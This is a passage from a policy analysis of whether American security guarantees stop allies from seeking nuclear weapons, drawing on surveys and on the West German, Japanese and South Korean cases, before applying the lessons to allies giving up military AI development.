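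The attitudes in her sample fit this account. Fifty-one percent of respondents trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all, and 83 percent thought using them could not be morally justified. Approval did not differ significantly depending on whether Russia had used nuclear weapons in the imagined attack. Sukin takes this as a sign that people were reacting to American behavior.

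The experiment is weaker evidence that guarantees backfire than that they fail to substitute for nuclear weapons. About 245 people read each of the four versions in the table, so chance could easily produce a 3-point gap between two of them. The clearest statistical result is that credibility had different effects for the two kinds of response. Approval was about 3 points higher when a nuclear response was likely than when it was unlikely, but about 7 points lower when a conventional response was likely. Even this contrast was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only in the analysis with the most control variables. In the other two, it narrowly met or narrowly missed the 10 percent level.

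The conventional results therefore weakly support substitution. Sukin suggests that guarantors who want their allies to show nuclear restraint might do better to promise conventional defense and be cautious about nuclear use. Support for spending on Britain's conventional forces did not change significantly in any version.

Sukin considers Britain a hard test for her theory, since the British are close to the United States and relatively willing to use force. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, and approving more money for an existing arsenal is a much smaller step than starting one. In an earlier experiment in South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, she also reported that a credible American commitment could increase support for a national bomb.

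In a dissertation on foreign military deployments, Sorg found that when an ally stationed nuclear weapons or troops in a country, people there felt less need for defense, as the substitution argument predicts, but did not necessarily feel better protected. An ally's forces may therefore reduce demand for national weapons without reassuring people, perhaps by making defense seem less urgent. Public opinion in the host country could then shift quickly in a crisis.

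*NATO's Nuclear Types* reports a survey in ten NATO countries, taken during Russia's war in Ukraine, that found strong national differences in how people wanted to manage the nuclear alliance. The options considered range from hedging between the guarantor and the adversary to building independent forces to gain more influence over the guarantor.

### What officials and experts say about abandonment

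Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to build nuclear weapons, so the views of officials and experts matter too. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign-policy officials and experts from sixteen European NATO countries answered a survey about losing American protection. Nineteen percent were serving officials and another 31 percent had worked in government. Respondents rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons from 1 to 5, then rated it again for several hypothetical situations presented in random order.

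| Situation | Average support (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.9 |
| Their country doubles its defense spending | 2.06 |
| Washington will not defend them unless they spend more on defense | 2.18 |
| Washington refuses to defend them, or withdraws its troops, whatever they do | 2.35 |

As the substitution argument predicts, support for nuclear weapons rose most when American protection disappeared with no way to get it back, and less when the ally could keep it by spending more. Nearly half of the respondents named the American alliance as the most important reason their government was not seeking nuclear weapons.

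But the changes were small, the largest being less than half a point on a five-point scale. Most respondents still opposed a national bomb even if the United States refused to defend them. Many also cited international norms and national identity as reasons for restraint, and those reasons would remain if the United States broke its promise. So for most of these countries, the guarantee seems to be one of several barriers to a nuclear program.

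The threat in this survey concerned defense budgets, so the results are weak evidence of how governments respond when an ally threatens to leave over a weapons program. A government might well consider building a bomb if its ally threatens to leave over low defense spending, but if the threat is about the bomb itself, building one would end the ally's protection.

The sample was also small and not representative. Respondents had a reason to exaggerate, since American officials might be less willing to abandon an ally if they expected that to cause proliferation. If many respondents exaggerated, the true effect is even smaller than the survey suggests. The war in Ukraine may have raised interest in a bomb by making Russia seem more dangerous, or lowered it because the American and NATO response reduced fears of abandonment.

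### South Korean polls and government decisions

In South Korea, public support for a national bomb rose from about 56 percent in 2010 to about 76 percent in 2025, according to the Asan Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Seoul. A Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll in December 2021 found 71 percent support. When asked to choose between a South Korean arsenal and American nuclear weapons stationed in the country, 67 percent of respondents preferred their own and 9 percent the American ones.

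South Korea has had an American defense treaty since 1953 and hosts about 28,500 American troops. If guarantees simply substituted for nuclear weapons, South Korean support for nuclear weapons would be much lower. North Korea's growing arsenal and distrust of the guarantee each explain some of that support. Prestige does too, and about a quarter of the supporters in the Chicago Council's poll gave it as their main reason.

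South Korean elites are more cautious. In a survey published in 2024, the political scientist Victor Cha found that 53 percent opposed a national nuclear program. A majority said, however, that they would support one if the November 2024 American election, which Donald Trump won, led to an "America First" policy that belittled allies and pulled back from commitments.

Even so, South Korea has remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, which repeated South Korea's commitment to the treaty and created a new forum for the two countries to discuss American nuclear planning. Yoon may have been using public support for a bomb as bargaining leverage, much as earlier allies used their nuclear programs. If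 so, polls that show strong demand for a bomb can help a government obtain a better guarantee without a weapons program.

Pollsters also rarely ask people to weigh the consequences of getting the bomb, which for South Korea could include sanctions, the loss of imported reactor fuel and the end of the American alliance. Dalton (2026) argues that those who favor "friendly proliferation", the spread of nuclear weapons to American allies, neglect these consequences too, and he calls the hope that the bomb would solve a state's security problems wishful thinking. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, which uses a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, argues that the same person can support both nuclear deterrence and nuclear disarmament. Someone who tells a pollster that South Korea should have the bomb may also want every country to give it up.

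There is some evidence that officials respond to public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees were more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a non-nuclear adversary if they learned that the public supported it. But the experiment concerned the use of existing weapons, and a decision to acquire them takes years and involves many more people. Research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer suggests that elites and ordinary citizens respond to experimental treatments in similar ways even when their starting views differ. If that holds here, Sukin's results may indicate how officials would react to a change in a guarantee, but her percentages would be a poor guide to how many officials want a bomb.

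Governments have also made decisions about nuclear weapons without consulting the public. In January 1947 Clement Attlee and a small committee of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, and most of the cabinet did not know. Park Chung Hee ran South Korea's program under an authoritarian government that no election could easily remove. Public opinion probably matters more in a present-day democracy, where a nuclear program would be hard to hide and would require withdrawal from a popular treaty. Even there, it limits or widens a government's choices more than it determines them. Three-quarters of South Koreans support having nuclear weapons, but their government has not built them.

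## Protection and pressure in West Germany, Japan and South Korea

Case histories can show what the datasets miss, such as private threats and the order of events. West Germany, Japan and South Korea should be favorable cases for the substitution argument, because each had a defense treaty with the United States, American troops on its soil and American nuclear weapons there or nearby. If protection removed the demand for a bomb, these allies should have shown little interest in one while the guarantee looked strong, and more when it weakened.

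Gerzhoy, by contrast, thinks that an ally in danger will want nuclear weapons however strong its guarantee is today, because it can never be sure of the guarantor's future intentions, according to Miller's *Article Review 50* (2016). The guarantor tries to stop the ally by threatening to leave, while promising to stay if the ally gives up its program. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on the guarantor's forces. Gerzhoy counts 12 American clients out of 27 that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, including several that hosted large American garrisons.

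In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) studied the same three allies using archival records and has doubts about both accounts. He finds that an alliance is better at keeping an ally from starting a nuclear program than at stopping one, and that allies judge a guarantee mainly by the conventional forces the guarantor keeps in their region. Once a program exists, he thinks, Washington gets more leverage from its control over credit and technology than from a threat to leave.

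### West Germany

West Germany faced Soviet-bloc armies stronger than NATO's on its eastern border. In 1954, in return for sovereignty, it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, and it joined NATO the next year. The United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops there, along with nuclear weapons that West German units had physical access to. Miller thinks this was perhaps the strongest commitment Washington has ever made to an ally.

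President Eisenhower's "New Look" defense policy relied on nuclear weapons so that the United States could spend less on soldiers. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government doubted that Washington would start a nuclear war over a limited attack, and feared what would happen to Germany if it did. In 1955 a NATO exercise called Carte Blanche simulated a nuclear war in which West Germany suffered more than five million casualties. In July 1956 the New York Times reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Arthur Radford, wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that Europe was losing confidence in the United States. That autumn he predicted in another letter that American troops would leave Germany within four years.

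By December 1957 West Germany had quietly begun a project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. It ended in June 1958 because Charles de Gaulle cancelled it soon after returning to power in France, not because of American pressure or reassurance.

The start of the project fits the substitution argument. Adenauer's loss of faith in the Americans explains the timing, but a growing Soviet threat does not, because relations between Bonn and Moscow had been improving since 1955. The United States lost credibility without withdrawing any troops. The newspaper report was unconfirmed, and Eisenhower decided against taking divisions out of Europe, partly because of the effect on Adenauer.

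The project also risked a dangerous Soviet reaction. Lanoszka accepts the historian Marc Trachtenberg's view that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev provoked the Berlin crisis of 1958 because he feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. *Stuck Onshore* (2024) argues that West Germany's exposure to a preventive Soviet attack did more to keep American troops in Europe than the European allies' lack of resources or wish to save money. Eisenhower wanted the allies to replace those troops with their own forces, but they knew that the Soviet Union might attack before they had built those forces. On this account, a national program was a poor substitute for the guarantee, because the country would have needed the guarantee to survive until its own weapons were ready.

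Lanoszka finds no West German plan to build a bomb after 1958, but he does find a persistent refusal to rule one out. Adenauer told President Kennedy that the promise of 1954 held only as long as circumstances did not change. Kennedy's strategy of flexible response, which would at first meet a conventional attack with conventional forces, did not reassure Bonn either. Franz Josef Strauss, the defense minister, thought it would lead Moscow to believe that a limited attack carried no nuclear risk. The New Look had raised fears that American troops would leave, while flexible response raised fears that the United States would not use its nuclear weapons.

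Washington's main answer was the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO nuclear force with crews from several countries. It would have given West Germany a share in nuclear decisions, but Britain and France did not want it, and the Soviet Union rejected any nonproliferation treaty that allowed it. The Johnson administration let the idea drop in 1965. Miller reads this as a serious blow to American assurances, after which Bonn again showed interest in nuclear weapons. He also asks how many troops and how much consultation a guarantee must include to satisfy an ally, a question he thinks Gerzhoy leaves open.

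In the same years, Washington threatened to withdraw troops from West Germany in a dispute over money. The foreign-currency cost of keeping American troops there rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962. American officials wanted Bonn to offset this cost by buying American weapons, and told West German officials that troop levels depended on the payments. In the first year of a 1964 agreement, Bonn paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. The threat was hard to believe because a withdrawal would also have weakened the American position against the Soviet Union, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had publicly promised to keep six divisions in West Germany for as long as they were needed.

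Gerzhoy's main evidence comes from the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In February 1968 Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, told Rainer Barzel, a senior West German legislator, that a country that refused the treaty and built its own weapons would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy argues that West German leaders then faced pressure they could not withstand.

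Lanoszka doubts that this threat was decisive. Bonn had already chosen not to build its own weapons, and Barzel left the warning out of his written summary for Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger. Jonas Schneider, who debated the case with Gerzhoy in *Correspondence* (2016), and Makreeta Lahti have pointed out that the Johnson administration chose patience and friendly persuasion. Kiesinger never signed the treaty, which politicians in his party and its Bavarian ally called a new Versailles. Strauss, by then finance minister, threatened to resign over it. Washington and Moscow made concessions, including a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one and a role for European inspectors, whom Bonn trusted more than Soviet ones not to steal industrial secrets.

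Willy Brandt became chancellor of West Germany in October 1969 and signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on November 28. He wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union treated the signature as a test of his sincerity. The Nixon administration mostly stayed out of the decision, and an American document from the time credited the absence of pressure with reducing German resistance. Parliament ratified the treaty in 1975, by which time West Germany could enrich uranium and separate plutonium.

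Domestic politics therefore explains when West Germany signed, but it explains less well why even opponents came to think signing was unavoidable. Brandt warned that nobody would defend West Germany if it stayed outside the treaty, and his adviser Egon Bahr wrote in 1968 that straining relations with the American protector would be especially serious. Kiesinger admitted that in the end he could do nothing against a superpower. These men feared isolation whether or not anyone repeated Rostow's warning to them. Lanoszka calls this pressure diffuse, but it supports a weaker version of Gerzhoy's claim, in which West Germany depended so heavily on its guarantor that it had too much to lose by building a bomb, even without an explicit threat.

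### Japan

Japan had less to fear from invasion than West Germany, because neither the Soviet Union nor China could easily have landed an army in Japan in the 1950s. It needed American ships and aircraft more than infantry, so Eisenhower's New Look, which alarmed Bonn, suited it and caused little concern in Tokyo. Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi said in 1957 that the constitution did not entirely forbid nuclear weapons, but added that he had no intention of acquiring them.

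On October 16, 1964, during the Tokyo Olympics, China exploded its first nuclear device. Within two months, Kei Wakaizumi recommended in a report for the Cabinet Research Office that Japan develop the capacity to build nuclear weapons by investing in satellites, missile technology and nuclear power. Later in the decade, Japanese leaders watched the American war in Vietnam go badly and heard President Nixon ask Asian allies to do more for their own defense. From 1970, either Japan or the United States could end their security treaty with a year's notice.

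Prime Minister Eisaku Sato's government commissioned a secret study of nuclear weapons from four university scholars. The first volume, in 1968, covered the technical and economic questions and advised keeping the potential to build weapons. The second, in 1970, advised against an independent arsenal. The scholars argued that Japan was too small and crowded to absorb a nuclear attack, and that a bomb would provoke its communist neighbors and Washington. Lanoszka notes that few officials saw the study, so its influence on policy is unclear. Ladha thinks the Japanese leaked their feasibility studies to American officials to secure an extension of the treaty. If so, the studies were a bargaining tool as well as an honest inquiry.

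Sato also announced three principles in the late 1960s: Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them onto its territory. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974, partly for this policy. In private he called the pledge unnecessary, because it got in the way of negotiating the return of Okinawa, where the United States had its largest bases and kept nuclear weapons. He then secretly agreed that the Americans could bring nuclear weapons back there, contrary to the third principle, so his public renunciation of nuclear weapons depended on American ones.

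Meanwhile Japan developed the technology it would need for a weapon. In 1969 a government committee made gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, a national priority and gave researchers a billion yen. After some early success their budget rose tenfold. Most of this spending came before the 1973 oil crisis, so the crisis cannot explain it. Japan had few fuels of its own and good reasons to want nuclear power anyway, but the same centrifuges could enrich uranium for reactors or weapons. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976. An American diplomat guessed that a small, influential group in Tokyo wanted to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons.

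American officials were uneasy about the delay, but the Ford administration held back because they thought that pushing Japan hard would do more harm than good. Lanoszka attributes the ratification mainly to domestic politics and to an inspection agreement that satisfied Japanese industry. Japan therefore offers little evidence for Gerzhoy's view. The evidence for protection is also ambiguous, because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made nuclear weapons deeply unpopular, and a democratic government would have struggled to build them even without an ally. The case suggests that a country can hedge for decades while under a guarantee.

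### South Korea

In South Korea the guarantee weakened visibly. Nixon said on Guam in July 1969 that the United States would keep its treaties and its nuclear shield but expected threatened Asian allies to supply most of the soldiers for their own defense. Lanoszka (2019) writes in *False Alarm* that this Nixon Doctrine did not worry President Park Chung Hee at first. South Korean troops were fighting in Vietnam, and Park thought Washington would keep its own forces in Korea in return.

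In July 1970 Nixon announced that 20,000 American troops, about a third of those in South Korea, would leave within a year. The 7th Infantry Division went home in 1971. North Korea was then more industrialized than the South, had a stronger conventional army and had Soviet and Chinese support. It had also been attacking across the demilitarized zone since 1966. Park responded by starting a secret nuclear weapons program.

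The program depended on foreign suppliers. Park's government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials were watching for such purchases after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975 but went ahead with the French deal. Washington then held up financing for a power reactor that Seoul wanted to buy. In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that the plant put at risk both South Korea's access to American nuclear technology and the wider security partnership. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976.

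Washington still had to deal with the fear that had started the program. Jimmy Carter campaigned in 1976 on withdrawing all American ground troops from South Korea, and he began planning the withdrawal as president. In mid-1977 a South Korean nuclear scientist told the American ambassador that one way to prevent a weapons program would be to give South Korea the same nuclear umbrella as Japan. The ambassador was astonished, because the defense treaty and the American tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea already provided one. The remark suggests that some South Koreans cared more about the planned withdrawal than about the nuclear weapons still in place. Carter abandoned his plan in 1979, but South Korea continued to violate international inspection rules into the early 1980s.

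### Reading the three cases side by side

In these cases, the protection reading is strongest at explaining how nuclear efforts begin. West Germany and South Korea each started a weapons project after their leaders came to expect an American withdrawal, and Japan's hedging intensified as the United States pulled back from Vietnam. Gerzhoy's account can explain why even a well-defended ally might want a bomb, since no promise is certain to last. But that doubt is constant, so it does not explain why interest rose when it did.

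South Korea provides the best evidence that American pressure, rather than protection, ended a weapons effort. It gave up the French plant after American threats, without a new guarantee strong enough to explain the change of mind. In West Germany, American pressure limited the choices that leaders thought they had, but they took the final step for other reasons. Japan faced little American pressure, so its case offers little evidence either way. *Nuclear Weapons, Military Alliances, and the Fall-Out of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Lanoszka, 2023) calls the continued American presence "only part of the explanation" for restraint, alongside changes of leadership, domestic politics and the international situation.

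Lanoszka also questions Gerzhoy's logic, asking how a threat of abandonment can turn an ally back from the bomb if fear of abandonment drove it there. The threat can still work, because an ally that complies keeps its protection. But making both the promise of protection and the threat believable is hard, as West Germany shows. Rusk's public promise to keep six divisions there reassured Bonn but undercut the officials who were hinting that the troops might leave.

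Scholars also disagree about which kind of dependence matters. Gerzhoy points to military dependence, and Lanoszka to economic and technological dependence. West Germany and South Korea both relied on American troops, but West Germany was rich and had its own nuclear industry, whereas South Korea needed loans and a plant from abroad. South Korea gave way within about two years of American officials discovering its program, while West Germany resisted making clear commitments for more than a decade. That difference supports Lanoszka's view, but it may also reflect the early stage of South Korea's program and Washington's greater concern about nonproliferation by the mid-1970s than in the 1950s.

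Miller has argued elsewhere that the United States acquired a credible reputation for punishing proliferators only in the 1970s, so West Germany could not have foreseen how hard Washington would push. He thinks the threat of sanctions then deterred other allies from starting nuclear weapons programs. Lanoszka replies that Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, and that both later resumed suspicious nuclear work. If other allies did not know about the pressure, they could not have learned much from it.

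His conclusion that prevention is easier than reversal may partly reflect differences between the allies rather than between the tools used on them. Allies that start a program usually have the strongest reasons to want one, so they would be harder to stop under any policy. All three countries also ended up without a bomb. Still, if he is right, timing matters a great deal for a joint AI project. Many governments already run military AI programs, so a guarantee offered to them now would have to reverse those programs, which is harder than preventing them.

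Lanoszka's emphasis on troops is consistent with Reiter and Poast's doubts about small tripwire forces. He thinks ground forces reassure an ally because they can fight and because their commanders plan jointly with the ally's officers, which also helps the guarantor restrain the ally. Park's behavior is the clearest support, since he ignored Nixon's speeches but reacted to the withdrawal of a division. However, West Germany's nuclear project began without any troop withdrawal, and Japan cared more about American sea and air power. The forces that make a promise believable seem to be those that would defeat the attack the ally most fears.

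### Allies that went further

Britain and France are the NATO allies that built nuclear arsenals. Britain is a poor test of whether a guarantee prevents nuclear programs, because its ministers chose to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed and soon after Congress had ended wartime nuclear cooperation. But Britain continued its program after gaining NATO's guarantee, testing a weapon in 1952, and later came to depend on American missiles for its deterrent.

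France is a stronger counterexample. It began serious work on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, with American troops in Europe and a treaty in force. Washington disapproved but had little to withhold, because France had its own uranium, reactors and engineers. Lanoszka notes that France, unlike Britain, needs no American technology to maintain its arsenal. Britain and France also had empires to defend when they decided to build nuclear weapons, and the North Atlantic Treaty left out most of their colonial territory. An ally with interests outside the area a guarantee covers still has a military reason to build its own weapons. France also wanted the prestige, and norms against nuclear weapons were still weak at the time.

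Taiwan pursued nuclear weapons under an American defense treaty in force since 1955. Its program began in 1967, after the Chinese test, and continued as Washington moved toward recognizing the government in Beijing. According to Ladha, Taiwanese leaders wanted the ability to build a weapon rather than a finished arsenal, because they feared that an arsenal would end American support. Taiwan stopped the program in 1977 under American pressure and restarted it in 1987, after the treaty had lapsed. Washington shut it down for good in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear engineer defected with evidence.

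Lanoszka also covers two smaller cases, Australia and Norway. Australia had a treaty but few American forces to back it, and it sought nuclear weapons until a Labor government came to power in 1972 and dropped the idea. This fits his view that a written promise means little without forces behind it, although an election rather than a redeployment ended the effort. Norway, on the Soviet border, largely abstained from seeking nuclear weapons for domestic reasons.

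He also compares the two Cold War alliances. By the 1970s, five of 14 NATO allies had at least considered nuclear weapons, against one of seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. This difference fits poorly with some scholars' view that democracies make the most reliable guarantors, but it may show only that an ally has fewer choices when its guarantor can invade it. The Soviet Union sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

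### What allies are saying and doing in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 Lanoszka attributed the fact that Donald Trump's criticism of allies had not led any of them to seek a bomb to American forces staying in place, with some even added in Germany. He warned in 2023 that an abrupt withdrawal without consulting the allies could change this. By 2026 allied leaders were openly discussing nuclear options even though large American garrisons remained in Europe and Asia. Dalton lists six friendly states with some public debate about getting their own nuclear weapons: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. All but Ukraine have a defense treaty with the United States. He thinks such talk used to be easy to dismiss as bargaining but is now common enough to take seriously.

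Poland's leaders have been among the most outspoken about nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Donald Tusk raised the question in March 2025, and in February 2026 President Karol Nawrocki said the country should begin work on nuclear defenses. The government has taken the more modest step of asking to join the NATO arrangement under which allied pilots train to deliver American bombs, according to iDNES.cz's *Polsko míří k jaderným zbraním*, a November 2026 Czech report that draws on the Polish newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza. The warheads would probably stay in other countries, and Washington had not yet decided. Poland is talking about its own bomb while asking for a larger part in the guarantor's plans, much as Volpe's bargaining account would predict.

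Other European states are turning to France as a second guarantor. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France may deploy nuclear-capable Rafale aircraft in allied countries and share early warning and intelligence with them. According to Hindustan Times' *France's Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, ten states had joined by October: Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Poland, Greece, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark. Italy declined, and Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, the states most exposed to Russia, had not joined.

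France has about 290 operational warheads, far fewer than Russia, though Macron has said it will build more and stop publishing the total. It has never given these partners an explicit guarantee. Macron says only that France's vital interests have a European dimension, and he leaves their limits vague. De Gaulle asked Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France now faces the same question about trading Paris for Warsaw or Helsinki. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, described the French plan as a supplement to the American umbrella, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expected the process to take 10 to 15 years.

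German troops were due to take part in a French nuclear exercise in 2026 for the first time, Aylin Matlé reported in *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, a commentary for the British defense institute RUSI. But she complained that Europeans still had little idea how they would respond together in a crisis or what to do next. Ellison and Tielemans (2026) argue in *Europeanising NATO* that Europe has nuclear arsenals and growing conventional forces but no center for managing the nuclear relationship with Moscow. They also think that American ideas such as flexible response, which worried Strauss in 1961, make little sense for smaller states that only want to defend their territory.

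In October 2026, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported on an article in Foreign Affairs by Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO. Daalder thinks extra American weapons in Europe would not restore trust, because allies doubt Washington would use the ones it already has. He also thinks national nuclear arsenals would take years to build, weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty and risk an arms race. He favors a new bargain that gives Europe a larger role in nuclear deterrence, modeled on the 1960s compromise in which most allies gave up nuclear weapons of their own for a voice in American planning.

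The changes in Asia have been quieter. In November 2025 Washington agreed to support steps toward uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for civilian use. This loosened the restriction that had helped Washington stop Park's program, and it would bring Seoul closer to Japan's position. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons, and the government responded by reaffirming its three non-nuclear principles. The American opinion writer Francis Sempa thinks the nuclear balance between the United States and China will decide whether Japan and South Korea build their own nuclear weapons, according to a September 2026 summary of his article on the Ukrainian news site iPress. He wants Washington to modernize its arsenal and expand missile defense to keep its promise to protect them believable.

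None of these allies is known to have started a weapons program. That is consistent with Lanoszka's view that troops matter more than speeches, but it would also be true if they had started one in secret, as Park did, or were still building up the means to start.

### Should Washington tolerate "friendly" proliferation?

Some analysts now argue that the United States should let trusted allies build the bomb, as Moritz Graefrath and Mark Raymond did in "America's Allies Should Go Nuclear" (Foreign Affairs, November 2025). Supporters expect that nuclear-armed allies would defend themselves, cost the United States less and let it concentrate on China. Dalton, who opposes the idea, points out that American officials had the same debate in the 1960s. William Foster, then head of the government's arms control agency, wrote in 1965 that Washington could not control which countries got the bomb or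 stay out of a war in which its allies might use it.

Dalton makes a similar argument about today. If a nuclear-armed Japan fought China over disputed territory, Beijing would have to plan for American involvement, and it might strike American forces in the region whatever Washington said. Allies with nuclear weapons might also take greater risks. He recalls that in 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, sent drones over Pyongyang to try to provoke a response that would justify martial law. An ally could also keep its nuclear weapons after the alliance ended. Washington overlooked Pakistan's bomb in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

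Limiting nuclear weapons to a few chosen countries would also be hard. A German bomb would give Poland a reason to want one, and because Japan and South Korea distrust each other, a bomb in either country would give the other a reason too. Russia and China might help their own partners in return. American assistance would also violate Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids nuclear states to help others acquire nuclear weapons.

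The ally would be in the most danger before its weapons were ready. Dalton estimates that it would remain vulnerable to attack, sabotage or sanctions until it had perhaps 100 warheads that could survive a first strike. It would want American protection during those years, but Washington might refuse. The cost would also be high. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, told Europeans in January 2026 that going it alone would mean spending 10 percent of their national income on defense instead of the 5 percent they had promised.

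These consequences should deter most allies, but they are less of a deterrent to an ally that already expects to lose American protection. Dalton acknowledges that threats to withdraw protection worked in the past but may not work now, because allies have probably already planned for an American departure. He also thinks Washington has less economic power over them than it had over South Korea in 1975. He proposes that the United States state openly what protection and economic cooperation an ally gets in return for restraint, and what it would lose by building a bomb. He admits that this may sound like old American policy. The proposal also requires allies to trust the promise to protect them, and warning them about what they would lose does not restore that trust.

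## How military AI differs from nuclear weapons as something to give up

West Germany, Japan and South Korea each gave up nuclear weapons before they had finished building any, so their armed forces lost nothing they relied on. Military AI is already in service, and the armies that have used it in war are buying more. An ally that left military AI to a guarantor would have to give up part of a working program, and some parts would be much easier to give up than others.

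### What armed forces use AI for in 2026

In Ukraine, AI tools process satellite images and drone footage, detect cyber threats and support logistics, according to *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS. Some drones can also attack without an operator. In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. The American defense magazine War on the Rocks (2026) describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement.

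The United States went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls it the first conflict in which the American military has used frontier AI at this scale. American and Israeli forces use AI to find and choose targets because it combines data and proposes options faster than a human staff can. That speed also makes errors easier to miss. According to War on the Rocks, an algorithm reportedly chose an Iranian school as a target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and human reviewers did not catch the mistake. Officers in Gaza reported spending about 20 seconds reviewing each target an algorithm had identified.

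Military headquarters also use AI for planning. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, writes that several of the American commands that run operations around the world use planning software from Onebrief, his employer. Most commands pay for such software from the accounts that also cover training and maintenance, and the Iran war has drained those accounts. Lackey acknowledges his commercial interest in more funding for AI software, but his description shows how routine this spending has become.

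The US budget request for fiscal year 2027 gives a sense of scale. The figures below come mainly from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), both from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself.

| Purpose | Request, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Drones and defenses against drones | 53.6 |
| Government-owned AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
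| Other autonomous and remotely operated systems | 20.6 |
| Cyber operations and security | 20.5 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
| AI for cyber operations, intelligence reports, production and maintenance | 0.5 |
| Nuclear forces, for comparison | 71.4 |

The drone figure overstates the role of AI. In the breakdown in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, $16.9 billion would go to unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defenses against them, $13.5 billion to logistics and only $4.5 billion to "collaborative autonomy", which covers software that lets machines work together.

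Congress may not provide most of this money. The drone and AI infrastructure requests depend on a separate one-time package of $350 billion, which appeared to have hit a dead end by early December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Senate's regular defense bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and drone defenses, about 12 percent of the request, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to funding core priorities with one-time money and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the previous package almost a year after it passed. Even so, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said the department might give up some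 expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones.

### Three layers of a national program

A national military AI program has three layers. Frontier training creates a new general-purpose model. Adaptation adjusts an existing model using the country's own data, such as sonar recordings or intelligence reports. Fielding means installing the adapted model in drones, networks and headquarters and teaching people to use it.

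Britain, for example, is strong in some layers and weak in others. It relies on American companies for frontier models. On August 24, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner of Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, allowing it to train its military systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. For fielding, its Defence Investment Plan sets aside more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030.

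The American armed forces also depend on outsiders for frontier training. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and four other companies to run frontier AI on its classified networks. An ally could also manage without training its own frontier models, but the Pentagon's American suppliers answer to American law, and it can replace one with another. In March it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to rule out uses such as fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI stepped in within hours. An ally with no frontier developer of its own would have to look for a replacement abroad. The Pentagon also seems to want more control, since its planned AI infrastructure includes a "strategic training core", which could be used either for frontier training or for adapting existing models.

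Fielding is the layer of military AI that allies are least likely to give up. American guarantees never replaced allies' conventional forces. By the 1970s, West Germany had almost half a million soldiers of its own alongside the American garrison. Today Washington would probably object if an ally stopped fielding AI. ELIAMEP, a Greek foreign policy institute, reports that American officials want Europe to take main responsibility for its conventional defense while the United States keeps the nuclear role. European defense spending rose 14 percent in 2025, to €864 billion.

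Adaptation would also be hard to give up. It uses some of a state's most sensitive information, and few governments would give a guarantor their raw intelligence so it could adapt models for them. Adaptation also makes a foreign model useful to an army with its own equipment, language and terrain.

This leaves the training of frontier models as the capability an ally would most likely give up. The division of labor would resemble the NATO arrangement in which allied pilots would deliver American nuclear bombs. An ally's armed forces would lose little at first if they could keep using and adapting the guarantor's models.

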